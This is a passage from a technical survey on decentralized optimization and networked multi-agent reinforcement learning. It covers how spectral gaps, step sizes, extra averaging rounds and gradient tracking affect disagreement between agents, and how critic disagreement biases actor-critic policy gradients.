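where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues except the 1 that belongs to agreement. The last column below is the square root of this average.

| 16 agents | λ | Bound λ/(1 − λ) | Noise, using λ alone | Noise, using all eigenvalues |
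|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Star | 0.9375 | 15 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Ring | 0.949 | 18.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Path | 0.987 | 77 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

Noise causes more disagreement on the star than on the ring or the path, even though the star has a larger spectral gap. On the star, 14 of the 15 disagreement patterns have the eigenvalue 0.9375 and so die out slowly, while only a few patterns die out slowly on the ring or the path.

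Takezawa and colleagues prove that the same average governs how gradient noise slows learning. On a ring, λ²/(1 − λ²) grows in proportion to K², but the average grows only in proportion to K. On a torus, λ²/(1 − λ²) grows in proportion to K and the average only logarithmically. The part of their bound that comes from persistent differences still depends on the spectral gap, and they regard this dependence as a limitation of the method, not of their proof.

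To test the role of the other eigenvalues, they trained 200 agents to recognise handwritten digits from the same data, using mixing matrices with the same λ but different remaining eigenvalues. They tuned the step size separately for each matrix. The final loss was higher when the average was higher, so λ alone did not determine how well the agents learned. In a second experiment, 25 agents trained a small neural network on pictures of clothing, and accuracy fell as the average rose. This held even when the agents had different data, where the theory predicts that the gap should matter too.

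### Smaller steps

Halving α roughly halves the disagreement from both sources, but the agents then need about twice as many rounds to cover the same distance. Chen and colleagues note that every usual order of learning and averaging leaves a steady error if the step size is constant and the agents' gradients differ. Versini and colleagues show that when differences between gradients dominate, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the largest amplification of a steady push and roughly in inverse proportion to the error the team will accept.

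Steps that shrink over time remove the error altogether, but the agents then approach the optimum more and more slowly. For strongly convex costs, Michelusi (2026), in *Decentralized Gradient Descent*, gives these rates for the distance from the optimum after t rounds:

- With exact gradients and exact messages, it shrinks like 1/t.
- With noisy gradients, it shrinks like 1/√t.
- With noisy messages, it shrinks like 1/t^(1/4), so a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

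Because the leading error is proportional to α, agents can also estimate it and subtract it. Versini and colleagues do this with a method based on Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. In the example with targets 1 and −1 and λ = 0.9, the agents settle 0.083 from the centroid with α = 0.01 and 0.153 with α = 0.02. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second reduces the distance to 0.013. The agents have to learn with two step sizes, but they don't need to know anything about the network.

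### More averaging per update

If agents average m times after each learning step, W becomes Wᵐ and λ becomes λᵐ. This costs m times as many messages per update. Agents could instead spend the same messages on steps that are m times smaller, averaging once after each. The table compares the two for a steady push with λ = 0.9, in units of αg:

| m | λᵐ | m averaging rounds per update | Steps m times smaller |
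|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

In this comparison, extra averaging never does worse than smaller steps, and it needs only one gradient where smaller steps need m. However, the additional gradients average out more of the noise in the centroid.

Running an even number of averaging rounds per update can increase disagreement if W has an eigenvalue near −1. For example, if two agents average with a W that has eigenvalue −0.9, they almost swap their numbers each round. With one round per update, a steady push apart leaves a disagreement of only 0.47αg. With two rounds, the eigenvalue becomes 0.81, so each agent gets most of its own number back and disagreement rises to 4.3αg.

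Agents can also reduce disagreement in fewer rounds with the accelerated averaging mentioned earlier, which uses their previous average. *Optimal Regret for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Online Learning* (2026) describes a version in which agents replace x(t) with (1 + θ)Wx(t) − θx(t−1), and the number of rounds needed for a given reduction in disagreement grows like 1/√(1 − λ) instead of 1/(1 − λ). *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) derives a method with the same improvement that preserves the network mean exactly.

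*Distributed Zeroth-Order Composite Finite-Sum Optimization via Incremental Variance Reduction* (2026) uses coefficients that change from round to round. With λ = 0.9, ten of these rounds leave at most 1.9% of the disagreement, compared with 35% for ten plain rounds. All agents have to know λ or agree on an upper limit for it that is below one.

Extra rounds are less useful when messages are noisy, because each exchange adds noise to the agents' parameters. Michelusi also argues that the best use of a limited budget changes during learning. When the error is large, agents may make enough progress by learning alone, and averaging becomes more important as they approach the optimum. *Budget-Constrained Multi-Consensus Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise varies the number of averaging rounds under a fixed budget. The remaining error in its bound is proportional to a parameter that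 sets the step size, so the agents still need small steps for high accuracy.

### Better weights

Better weights require no additional messages, but finding the best ones usually requires a map of the network, and the best choice depends on what causes the disagreement. On the 16-agent ring, changing the link weights from 1/3 to 0.482, the value that minimises λ, lowers the largest disagreement from persistent differences between agents from 18.7αg to 12.6αg. But it moves the smallest eigenvalue from −0.33 to −0.927, and the disagreement from independent noise rises from 1.21ασ to 1.32ασ. The weights that maximise the spectral gap are therefore better for agents with persistent differences but slightly worse for agents that differ only by noise.

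### Gradient tracking

Gradient tracking removes the effect of persistent differences without shrinking the step size. Each agent keeps a second set of numbers, its tracker yₖ, which estimates the mean update across the network. It moves along yₖ instead of its own update gₖ, and averages both its parameters and its tracker with its neighbours:

1. xₖ(t+1) = Σₗ wₖₗ (xₗ(t) + αyₗ(t))
2. yₖ(t+1) = Σₗ wₖₗ yₗ(t) + gₖ(t+1) − gₖ(t)

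The trackers start at yₖ(0) = gₖ(0). Averaging preserves their mean, and the last two terms replace each agent's old update with its new one, so the mean of the trackers always equals the mean of the current updates.

For the two agents with steady pushes in opposite directions, the trackers start at g and −g and shrink by a factor of λ each round. After t rounds, each agent is αg·tλᵗ from the centroid. With λ = 0.9, this distance peaks at about 3.5αg after nine or ten rounds, falls to 0.26αg after 50, and continues towards zero. Without tracking, it would settle at 9αg.

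Gradient tracking requires agents to send and store twice as many numbers. It may also make them more sensitive to noise, though earlier analyses differed on how much. Some bounds on the effect of noise grew with the inverse cube of the spectral gap, while a bound for symmetric W with no negative eigenvalues grew only with the inverse of the gap. Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed (November 2026) showed in *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking* that the location of the eigenvalues explains the difference.

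#### Two agents that almost swap

In their example, two agents have the same cost, (L/2)x², so tracking has no persistent differences to remove. Each agent's gradient has independent noise with variance σ². Each agent gives its own number a weight of (1 − λ)/2 and the other's a weight of (1 + λ)/2, so the eigenvalue for their disagreement is −λ. With λ = 0.9, the weights are 5% and 95%, and the agents almost swap numbers in each round.

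Disagreement stays bounded if αL < (1 − λ)(1 + λ)/λ. Its mean square then settles at exactly

α²σ²λ² / [(1 − λ² − λαL)((1 − λ)² + 2λαL)].

If λ is at least 1/2 and the step size also satisfies αL ≤ (1 − λ)²/16, this value lies between

α²σ²/9 and 2α²σ², each multiplied by 1/(1 − λ)³.

No general bound on squared disagreement can therefore avoid the inverse cube of the gap. The table gives the root-mean-square disagreement for very small steps, in units of ασ:

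| λ | Largest αL for the cubic bounds | Without tracking | With tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000625 | 1.5 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 0.00000625 | 5.0 | 702 |

The condition on the step size is strict, but in this example every step size that the paper's general convergence theorem allows satisfies it. With larger steps, the shared cost pulls the agents together. At λ = 0.9 and αL = 0.1, the mean squared disagreement is 43α²σ², compared with 426α²σ² for very small steps.

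#### Why eigenvalues near −1 cause it

An agent adds each gradient to its tracker in one round and subtracts it in the next. In between, averaging multiplies the gradient's noise by μ, so the subtraction leaves μ − 1 times the original noise in the tracker. Almost nothing remains if μ is near 1, but if μ is near −1, the remainder is about twice the size of the original noise. It then changes sign every round, as the agents' disagreement does, so each new movement adds to the disagreement.

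Alghunaim and colleagues calculate this effect exactly for small steps. Up to sign, noise of size 1 in a pattern contributes αμʲ(j(1 − μ) − μ) to the disagreement after j + 1 rounds. With μ = −0.9, the contribution grows from 0.9α after one round to 7.0α after ten, then fades. With μ = 0.9, it also starts at 0.9α but falls to zero after ten rounds and never exceeds 0.14α after that.

Summing the squares over all rounds gives 2μ²(1 − μ)²/(1 − μ²)³ · α²σ², which is 2/(1 + μ)² times the value without tracking. Tracking therefore roughly halves the squared disagreement from noise when μ is near 1 and greatly increases it when μ is near −1.

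One-way links can cause the same problem without any negative eigenvalues. On a one-way ring of three agents who give almost no weight to their own numbers, the eigenvalues other than 1 are complex and lie near the unit circle (the complex numbers with absolute value 1). The cubic growth can occur when an eigenvalue is near any point on that circle except 1.

#### The additive factor

For symmetric W, Alghunaim and colleagues measure the distance to each end of the spectrum separately. Let p be the distance from 1 to the largest eigenvalue other than the one for agreement, and ν the distance from −1 to the smallest eigenvalue. (If there is no positive eigenvalue besides the one for agreement, p is 1, and if there is no negative one, ν is 1.) The spectral gap is the smaller of p and ν. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the number of nonnegative and negative eigenvalues, again leaving out the one for agreement,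 each divided by K. With a suitable step size, the part of the centroid's squared error that noise causes after T rounds is of order

σ²/(KT) + (σ²/T²)(θ₁/p + θ₂/ν³),

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the costs. The first term shows the benefit of having K agents, which average out one another's noise. The second is the penalty for the network, and it fades behind the first once T is larger than about K(θ₁/p + θ₂/ν³).

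The best previous bound for symmetric W had 1/((1 − λ)ν²) in place of the factor in brackets. If ν = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the old factor is 100,000 and the new one is at most 1,000. θ₂ is a share of the eigenvalues, so a single negative eigenvalue in a large network adds only 1/(Kν³).

In the two-agent example, disagreement caused by noise never makes the centroid less accurate, because the agents' costs have the same curvature everywhere and their differences cancel out of the mean gradient. Disagreement can make the centroid less accurate in larger networks where paired agents almost swap numbers and the pairs are only weakly linked to one another. Each agent's cost has three times as much curvature above zero as below it, so the differences between agents on opposite sides of zero don't cancel out of the mean gradient, and disagreement pushes the centroid away from the optimum. On these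 networks, the centroid's error is at least of order 1/p + 1/ν³ in the second term, which matches the upper bound apart from constants and logarithms.

#### What this means for the choice of weights

Metropolis weights always give each agent's own numbers some weight in its average, so ν is at least 2/(1 + d), where d is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. On a ring, ν is 2/3 and the penalty is small. The penalty can be large when agents give little weight to their own numbers.

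On a 16-agent ring with weights of 1/3, noise causes a disagreement of 0.95ασ under tracking when steps are small. The link weight that minimizes λ, 0.482, increases the spectral gap but raises this disagreement to about 13ασ, roughly 14 times as much. Replacing W with (I + W)/2 prevents this increase but can reduce p by up to half.

#### Numerical experiments

In the first of three experiments, Alghunaim and colleagues simulated the two agents with gaps from 0.2 down to 0.0125, using 4,000 independent noise sequences and a step size well within the condition. The average squared disagreement differed from the exact formula by less than 0.6%. Over this range it scaled as the gap to the power −3.11, rather than exactly −3, because λ² in the formula also rises as the gap shrinks.

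The other two experiments involved no learning and computed the noise amplification directly from the eigenvalues. On two-way rings of 20 to 180 agents, each agent kept a share of its own number that shrank as the ring grew, so p and ν fell at different rates. The amplification grew like K^2.20, the factor 1/p + 1/ν³ like K^1.98, and the earlier factor like K^3.28, so the new factor follows the true growth much more closely. On one-way rings of 10 to 100 agents that each kept half of their own number, the amplification grew with the inverse square of the gap instead of the inverse cube.

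These experiments confirm the formulas, but they don't show how much noise matters for tracking in a realistic learning task. They also don't cover mixing matrices that change from round to round, which are another way to avoid a small gap. *On graphs with finite-time consensus and their use in gradient tracking* (2023) and *On the Convergence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient-Tracking with Finite-Time Consensus* (2025) both study tracking combined with schedules that reach exact agreement after a fixed number of rounds. In the 2023 bound on squared disagreement, the noise term grows with the cube of the number of rounds in the schedule, which favours short schedules such as that of the one-peer exponential graph.

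## How does disagreement between value estimates affect the policies agents learn?

Disagreement between agents' value estimates affects the policies they learn. Each agent uses its own critic to improve its policy, so an error in that critic changes the direction of the policy update.

In the usual setting, K agents share one environment and all see its state s. Agent k draws an action aₖ from its own policy, with parameters θₖ, and receives a private reward rₖ. Together the agents aim to maximise J, the expected discounted sum of their average reward r̄. They average their critics but not their policies.

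### Why each agent needs the team's value

Given the state, the agents choose their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' own probabilities. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and only one term in it depends on θₖ. Up to a constant factor, agent k's part of the gradient of J is therefore

∇ₖJ = E[ψₖ · A(s, a)], with ψₖ = ∇ log πₖ(aₖ | s).

Here πₖ is agent k's policy, a lists all the agents' actions, and A is the team's advantage. The vector ψₖ, called the score, is the direction in which agent k would move its parameters to make its action more likely. The agent can compute the score on its own, but not the advantage.

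An agent that used only its own reward could learn the opposite of what the team needs. Suppose shipping stock to a neighbour lowers a warehouse's reward by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 3. Using only its own reward, the warehouse would learn not to ship. Shipping raises the average reward of the two warehouses by 1, so the team's gradient favours it.

The TD error r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state, equals the advantage on average if V is the team's true value function. Averaging critics gives each agent an estimate of V, but the agent still lacks r̄. Researchers have tried four ways around this:

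- Agents learn an action-value critic, which estimates the team's future reward for each state and joint action and so already includes r̄. Every agent then has to observe everyone's actions.
- Agents learn a model that predicts the average reward.
- Agents average their rewards over several rounds of messages, after adding noise to hide the exact amounts.
- Agents compute TD errors from their own rewards and average those. If their critics agree, the mean of these errors is the team's TD error.

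### From critic error to a biased gradient

Suppose agent k knows r̄ exactly but uses its own linear critic, φ(s)ᵀxₖ, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state. Let x* be the parameters that a central TD learner would settle at. Compared with a critic that has parameters x*, agent k's TD error is off by

γφ(s′)ᵀ(xₖ − x*) − φ(s)ᵀ(xₖ − x*).

The term with φ(s) adds noise to the gradient but no bias. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, so the scores average to zero over the agent's own actions in any given state. Multiplying the scores by a number that depends only on the state keeps that average at zero.

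The term with φ(s′) does cause bias, because the agent's action can influence the next state. If the features have length at most 1 and the scores at most C, the bias in agent k's gradient is at most

γC‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ γC(‖xₖ − x̄‖ + ‖x̄ − x*‖).

The first distance on the right-hand side is agent k's share of the disagreement, and the second is the centroid's error. An agent whose actions do not affect the next state has no such bias, however wrong its critic is.

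For 16 agents with α = 0.01 and G = 1, the bound on disagreement was 0.187 on the ring and 0.015 on the hypercube. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1, disagreement can therefore bias the agents' policy gradients by a root mean square of up to about 0.17 on the ring and 0.014 on the hypercube.

The effect on the policies follows from a standard argument. Let b be the bias of all the agents' gradients together, η the actor's step size, and L a limit on how fast the gradient of J changes. If η is at most 1/L, one policy update without sampling noise gives

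new J ≥ old J + (η/2)(‖∇J‖² − ‖b‖²).

As long as the true gradient is larger than the bias, the update improves the policies. Adding up T updates shows that the average of ‖∇J‖² is at most

2(J_max − J_start)/(ηT) + the average of ‖b‖².

The first term shrinks as the agents keep learning, but the second remains. For the 16 agents, ‖b‖² is 16 times the mean squared bias, so the second term is up to 0.45 on the ring and 0.003 on the hypercube. Agents can lower it with smaller critic steps or more averaging rounds, in which case the network causes a delay instead of a lasting error.

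Hairi, Liu and Lu (2022), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this form that also covers sampling noise. One of its terms is 72K times the squared distances ‖xₖ − x*‖², summed over agents and averaged over policy updates.

### The centroid follows a central learner

Proofs in this field usually bound the two distances separately, showing that the centroid moves almost as a central learner would and that the agents stay close to the centroid.

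With linear critics in a shared environment, the first part holds exactly. In 2020, Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Decentralized TD Tracking with Linear Function Approximation and its Finite-Time Analysis*, used this fact to study agents that evaluate fixed policies. Agent k's update direction is

gₖ = [rₖ + γφ(s′)ᵀxₖ − φ(s)ᵀxₖ]φ(s).

All agents see the same s and s′, and the expression is linear in xₖ. The mean over agents is therefore

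[r̄ + γφ(s′)ᵀx̄ − φ(s)ᵀx̄]φ(s),

which is the update of a central learner that has parameters x̄ and receives the average reward. However far apart the agents are, their disagreement does not disturb the centroid. It does harm only because each agent uses its own critic, rather than the centroid, to improve its policy.

Each agent's update gₖ differs from the mean update by (rₖ − r̄)φ(s) plus a term proportional to the disagreement itself, so G depends on how unequal the private rewards are. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their root-mean-square distance from r̄ is at most 1/2. Some agents usually receive higher rewards than others in particular states, so the difference persists, and a small spectral gap amplifies persistent differences most.

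In other settings, the centroid's update is perturbed. If the update is not linear in the parameters, the mean of the agents' updates differs from the update at the centroid by up to L times the mean disagreement, where L now bounds how fast an agent's update changes with its parameters. In the belief-sharing study, the critics are linear, but the agents hold different beliefs about the state, which has a similar effect.

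### How long before extra agents pay off

The same two parts explain how the network affects the convergence rate. Suppose K agents minimise a strongly convex cost using noisy gradients, and the noise is independent across agents with variance σ².

1. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise in the centroid's update to σ²/K. With step size α, this leaves a squared error of order ασ²/K.
2. Disagreement perturbs the centroid's update. The squared disagreement is of order α²σ²/(1−λ)^q, where the power q depends on the method and the source of the disagreement.
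3. Each step removes a share of the initial error proportional to α. To forget the starting point within T steps, the agents need α of order 1/T, apart from a logarithm.

Substituting this α gives a squared error of order

σ²/(KT) + σ²/((1−λ)^q T²).

The leading term does not depend on the network, and it falls in proportion to the number of agents. This is known as linear speed-up. The network term fades faster, but it can be much larger at first. It drops below the leading term once

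T ≥ K/(1−λ)^q.

Alghunaim and colleagues use a gap of 0.001 to illustrate how much q matters. Raising q from 1 to 2 makes this waiting time 1,000 times longer, and raising it to 3 makes it a million times longer. For 16 agents:

| q | Steps until the network term is the smaller one | Network term ÷ leading term after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 16 million | 16 |
| 3 | 16 billion | 16,000 |

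With q = 2, the bound for the 16 agents after a million steps is about the same as for one agent learning alone, whose error is of order σ²/T. With q = 3, the bound is about 1,000 times larger.

In ordinary averaging, q is 1 for noise and 2 for persistent differences. Under gradient tracking, eigenvalues near −1 can raise q to 3. The waiting time also depends on the starting point and on the largest step size that keeps learning stable.

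Adding agents can also shrink the spectral gap. On a large ring of K agents, the gap is about 13.2/K², so doubling K multiplies the waiting time by 8, 32 or 128 for q = 1, 2 or 3.

These rates apply to agents with independent noise. Agents in one shared environment see the same transitions, so averaging across them reduces the noise in their private rewards but not the randomness in the transitions. Hairi and colleagues' actor-critic analysis therefore has no linear speed-up, and the number of samples in its bound grows with K².

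### Networked actor-critic

The 2018 paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced networked actor-critic in this form, with a policy gradient formula for private policies and two algorithms. In one algorithm, agents observe everyone's actions and learn action-value critics. In the other, they learn state values and a linear model of the average reward. In both, agents average with their neighbours after every time step.

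Both algorithms use two step sizes that shrink over time, and the actor's shrinks faster. In the version that Hairi and colleagues ran for comparison, the critic's step was 1/t^0.65 and the actor's was 1/t^0.85, so after 10,000 steps the critic's was about six times as large. The policies then change slowly enough for the critics to keep up, and the shrinking critic steps drive disagreement towards zero.

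Zhang, Yang and colleagues proved that the method converges with linear critics as the number of steps approaches infinity. This guarantee requires a network condition that ensures agreement, but it does not show how much longer a poorly connected team takes to converge. Later researchers tried to determine this.

#### Tracking the TD update

Wang and colleagues applied gradient tracking to critics, with one averaging round per step. The analysis assumes that:

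- the states form a Markov chain that reaches every state and has no fixed period,
- the features are linearly independent and have length at most 1,
- rewards are bounded, and
- the network is connected, with two-way links and a doubly stochastic W.

With a small enough constant step size α, the centroid's squared error and the mean squared disagreement both shrink by a constant factor per iteration until they reach a level proportional to α. That level does not grow with the number of agents, K. In earlier bounds for distributed TD learning without tracking, it was proportional to Kα, so the same guarantee required a step size K times smaller.

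The paper's lemmas include λ explicitly as the factor by which averaging shrinks disagreement, which is correct for symmetric W. The proof also multiplies the effect of the trackers by (1+λ)/(1−λ), which is about 38 on the 16-agent ring. λ appears in the main theorems only through the constants.

In a simulation with 100 agents on a random network, tracking lowered disagreement by several orders of magnitude, and the agents reached the same solution with and without it. The linear structure predicts this because the centroid follows the same central update in both cases, so tracking can only bring the agents closer to the centroid.

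#### Policies that change

Two groups working at the same time then proved the first finite-time results for agents that also improve their policies. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied discounted rewards. Each policy update has three stages:

1. The agents update their critics several times, each time using a batch of transitions and one averaging round. They then average the critics for some extra rounds without learning.
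2. They collect another batch, multiply each reward by a random factor close to 1 to hide its exact value, and average these noisy rewards for several rounds.
3. Each agent estimates its own policy gradient from the averaged rewards and its own critic, and updates its policy.

In addition to assumptions like those of Wang and colleagues, they require that the scores are bounded and change smoothly with the policy. Their bound on ‖∇J‖² adds up a term that shrinks with the number of policy updates, terms that shrink with the batch sizes, the error of the best linear critic, and terms for the network. The network terms are proportional to λ²ᵐ, where m is the number of averaging rounds. (For nonsymmetric W, the singular value σ takes the place of λ.)

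Because λ appears explicitly in the theorem, a designer can calculate how many rounds a network needs. The theorem requires at least ln K/(2 ln(1/λ)) rounds for the rewards, which is 27 on the 16-agent ring and 3 on the hypercube. Reducing the network terms by each further factor of ten takes 22 more rounds on the ring and between two and three more on the hypercube.

To bring ‖∇J‖² down to ε, the agents need order ln(1/ε) averaging rounds per policy update. In total, they need order (1/ε) ln(1/ε) averaging rounds and order (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) samples, which matches the best known sample bound for a central learner. Large batches avoid most of the messages because the agents don't have to communicate after every time step.

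On a ring of six agents, the 2018 algorithm that learns a model of the average reward gave estimates that were off by more than 100%. Averaging the noisy rewards on the same network gave errors between 0.001% and 0.01%.

Hairi and colleagues studied long-run average reward and had the agents average their TD errors instead of their rewards. No agent needs to see another agent's actions. Each critic step uses one averaging round. Each policy update needs additional rounds to average the TD errors, and the number of these rounds grows like ln(K/ε). The totals depend on ε in the same way as those of Chen and colleagues.

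#### A constant that hides the network

Hairi and colleagues' bound uses 1 − w^(K−1) in place of λ, where w is the smallest positive weight in W. Researchers often use such factors for networks whose links change from round to round. When W is fixed and symmetric, λ bounds the same quantity and is usually far smaller than 1 − w^(K−1).

The difference is large even on the small networks in the experiments. On a ring of ten agents, each agent gave its own number a weight of 0.4 and each neighbour's a weight of 0.3, so λ = 0.885 and 38 rounds are enough to cut disagreement a hundredfold. With 1 − 0.3⁹ in place of λ, the formula gives about 234,000 rounds.

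The theorem also restricts the critic's step size to about half of w^(K−1), or 0.00001 on this ring. The experiments used 0.1, about 10,000 times as much, and the agents still learned better policies than with the 2018 algorithm, even though that algorithm lets agents see everyone's actions. The restriction therefore comes from the proof rather than from the method.

The number of averaging rounds, of order (1/ε) ln(K/ε), treats 1/w^(K−1) as a constant, which is correct only for a fixed team. On a ring, that factor grows exponentially with the number of agents K, while 1/(1−λ) grows only with K², so a count that uses λ in place of that factor is better for comparing networks.

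### Critics that are neural networks

Most practical systems use neural networks as critics, and averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their estimates. Suppose a critic with parameter x outputs max(0, x), and two agents have x = −1 and x = 1. Their estimates are 0 and 1, with mean 0.5, but a critic with the averaged parameter, x = 0, outputs 0.

The mean of the agents' updates then no longer equals the update at the average of their parameters. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods*, point out that this causes a systematic bias that no number of averaging rounds can remove. In their method, each agent trains its own deep critic for many steps on its private rewards, and only then do the agents average their critics. To bound the bias, they compare the averaged critic with a hypothetical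 critic trained throughout on the average of the agents' rewards.

The bias shrinks as the critics take more training steps and as the networks get larger, but it shrinks very slowly with width. One term in the bound is proportional to the width to the power −1/24, so halving it through width alone would require networks almost 17 million times wider. Depth helps more, because the term also falls with the fourth power of the depth.

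The agents average twice per policy update, once for the critics and once for the TD errors. Each averaging step takes a number of rounds that grows like ln(K^1.5/ε). Here too, the formula expresses the effect of λ through 1 − w^(K−1). After T policy updates, the team's expected reward is within order 1/T of the best possible, apart from the remaining error terms.

In a simulated navigation task, the agents learned well when they used averaged TD errors, but their rewards fell when they used the critics' action values without subtracting a baseline for the state. In another experiment, several language models, each with its own reward model, answered the same prompts, and all of their rewards rose during training.

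In *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025), agents average their critics once per critic step, and their actors exchange nothing. Each critic is a wide neural network with one trained layer, and every agent sees the global state and everyone's actions. Communication links may change over time and may be one-way, as long as the averaging matrix W stays doubly stochastic and the links within every window of D rounds together connect the network. As with linear critics, the proof bounds the squared error of each policy gradient by its sampling variance plus a multiple of the critic's mean squared error.

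In one of the paper's lemmas, λ is the largest σ of any round's matrix or a fixed number just below 1, whichever is smaller. Disagreement shrinks by a factor of λ^(1/D) per round, while learning adds new differences. λ does not appear in the final bounds because the method gives all agents the same initial parameters and keeps them within a fixed distance B of those parameters. With n neurons, the outputs of any two critics can differ by at most 2B·n^(1/2−p), where p is a constant above 1/2 that scales down the output. For wide networks, this bound is very small even if the agents never average.

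The drawback is that, by the same calculation, no critic's output can move more than B·n^(1/2−p) from its initial value, which shrinks towards zero as the critic widens. For a fixed B, very wide critics can therefore represent only value functions close to zero, although the convergence result assumes that they can represent the true one. The absence of λ from this bound does not show that the communication network is unimportant.

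The analyses compare as follows:

| Analysis | Critics | Averaging rounds | Place of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) | Linear | One per time step | No finite-time rate |
| Wang and colleagues (2020), fixed policies | Linear | One per step, for parameters and trackers | Open in the lemmas, inside the constants of the rate |
| Chen and colleagues (2022) | Linear | One per critic step; per policy update, order ln(1/ε) more for critics and for rewards | Open |
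| Hairi and colleagues (2022) | Linear | One per critic step; per policy update, order ln(K/ε) more for TD errors | Hidden behind the smallest weight |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Deep networks | Order ln(K^1.5/ε), twice per policy update | Hidden behind the smallest weight |
| Dai and colleagues (2025) | Wide networks | One per critic step | Open in a lemma, absent from the final bounds |

### What agreement does not secure

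Even if every agent had a perfect critic, the team could still learn poor policies. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples.

#### Stuck at a poor agreement

In the first example, two agents each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Nothing is hidden, and the state never changes. If the agents choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

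J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Agent 1's gradient is 3q − 1, so if agent 2 chooses action a less than a third of the time (q < 1/3), agent 1 does better by choosing b more often. The same holds for agent 2 with the roles swapped. When p and q both start below 1/3, the agents end up always choosing b and earn 1 instead of 2. With exact gradients and small steps in p and q, this happens whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of 2/9 of all possible starting points.

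Neither agent can get out of this outcome by itself, because a change by one agent only creates a mismatch. A central controller that chose probabilities for the four joint actions would not get stuck this way, because its expected reward is linear in those probabilities. The agents already know the exact team reward here, so a larger spectral gap would not help them.

Two analyses seem to contradict this, but they guarantee the best possible policies only up to an error term that measures how well the team's scores can reproduce its advantages. One is the deep-critic analysis. The other, by Chen and colleagues, covers a variant that uses natural gradients, which account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

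When each agent has its own policy, the scores can only represent an advantage as the sum of one number for agent 1's action and one for agent 2's. The reward for matching cannot be written as such a sum. If both agents choose at random with equal probabilities, even the best sum misses the advantage of every joint action by 0.75. The guarantees therefore do not rule out the poor outcome. They are informative when the agents' contributions roughly add up, but much less informative when the task requires coordination.

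#### Hidden states

The second example concerns partial observation. A system is in state L, R or M, and the team earns 1 in L or R and 0 in M. Agent 1 chooses between actions ℓ and r without seeing the state, and the other agent makes no choices. Action ℓ keeps the system in L if it is there, and moves it from R to M and from M to L. Action r does the same with L and R exchanged.

If agent 1 chooses ℓ half the time, the team earns 2/3 on average and the policy gradient is zero. The advantage of ℓ is +1/3 in state L and −1/3 in state R, and these cancel because the agent cannot tell the states apart. But choosing ℓ a quarter of the time would earn 10/13, or about 0.77. An agent with a zero gradient can therefore still have a better policy available, even when it knows all values exactly.

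In practice, this trap is easier to escape than the coordination trap. Choosing ℓ half the time is agent 1's worst policy, so any noise in its gradient would push it away from that policy, and its reward would then rise. But training could easily start there, since untrained policies often give all actions equal probability.

#### A remedy and its price

Zhang and colleagues also analyse a learning algorithm for agents that see only their own local states. The agents do not average critics, so the algorithm has no mixing matrix. Each agent learns a critic for its own reward from the states and actions within k links of it, and adds up the critics of the agents in that neighbourhood. The guarantee includes an error that further training does not remove, but this error shrinks geometrically with k if agents' influence on one another fades with distance. The limited number of features in each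 critic adds a second error.

The two errors push the choice of k in opposite directions. In simulations of maintenance units in a row, agents whose critics had 16 features earned 0.676 per agent with k = 1 but 0.392 with k = 3. With 32 features, k = 3 did as well as k = 1.

Adding a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of each agent's policy, can help agents escape poor local optima. If the bonus is strong enough, only one optimum remains, and the agents' policies provably converge to it, up to errors from sampling, limited features and distance. This optimum maximizes the reward plus the bonus, so it can be far from the best policy for the reward alone.

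In the coordination example, a bonus with a weight above 0.75 leaves a single optimum, but the bonus also lowers the team's reward. With a weight of 1, each agent chooses action a about 80% of the time, and the team earns 1.33 instead of 2. With a weight of 2, each agent chooses it about 60% of the time, and the team earns 0.88, which is less than the 1 it would earn at the poor optimum.

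## What happens when agents average their policies?

Agents that average only their critics keep private policies, and disagreement affects their behaviour indirectly, through errors in the policy gradient. If agents also average their policy parameters, they all act by nearly the same rule, and any remaining disagreement is a difference in behaviour.

### When one policy can serve every agent

Averaging policies makes sense if the agents receive the same kind of input, choose among the same actions and share a goal. Examples are twenty-five controllers that each swing up a pole of a different length, or several copies of one robot that practise the same task to collect experience faster.

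Averaging does not suit agents that need different roles. Suppose a team of two earns 1 if its members choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. With separate policies, one agent can always pick a and the other b, so the team always earns 1. If averaging gives both the same policy, which picks a with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Adding each agent's number to its input solves the problem, because a single policy can then assign a to agent 1 and b to agent 2.

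Two neural networks with very different parameters can behave identically, and averaging their parameters can produce a network that behaves differently. For example, a network that outputs max(0, u₁s) + max(0, u₂s) for an input s computes the absolute value of s when u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, and also when the two weights are swapped. Averaging these two networks gives u₁ = u₂ = 0, which outputs 0 for every input. Such mismatches are much less likely when agents start from identical parameters and average their parameters often.

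### From parameter distance to lost return

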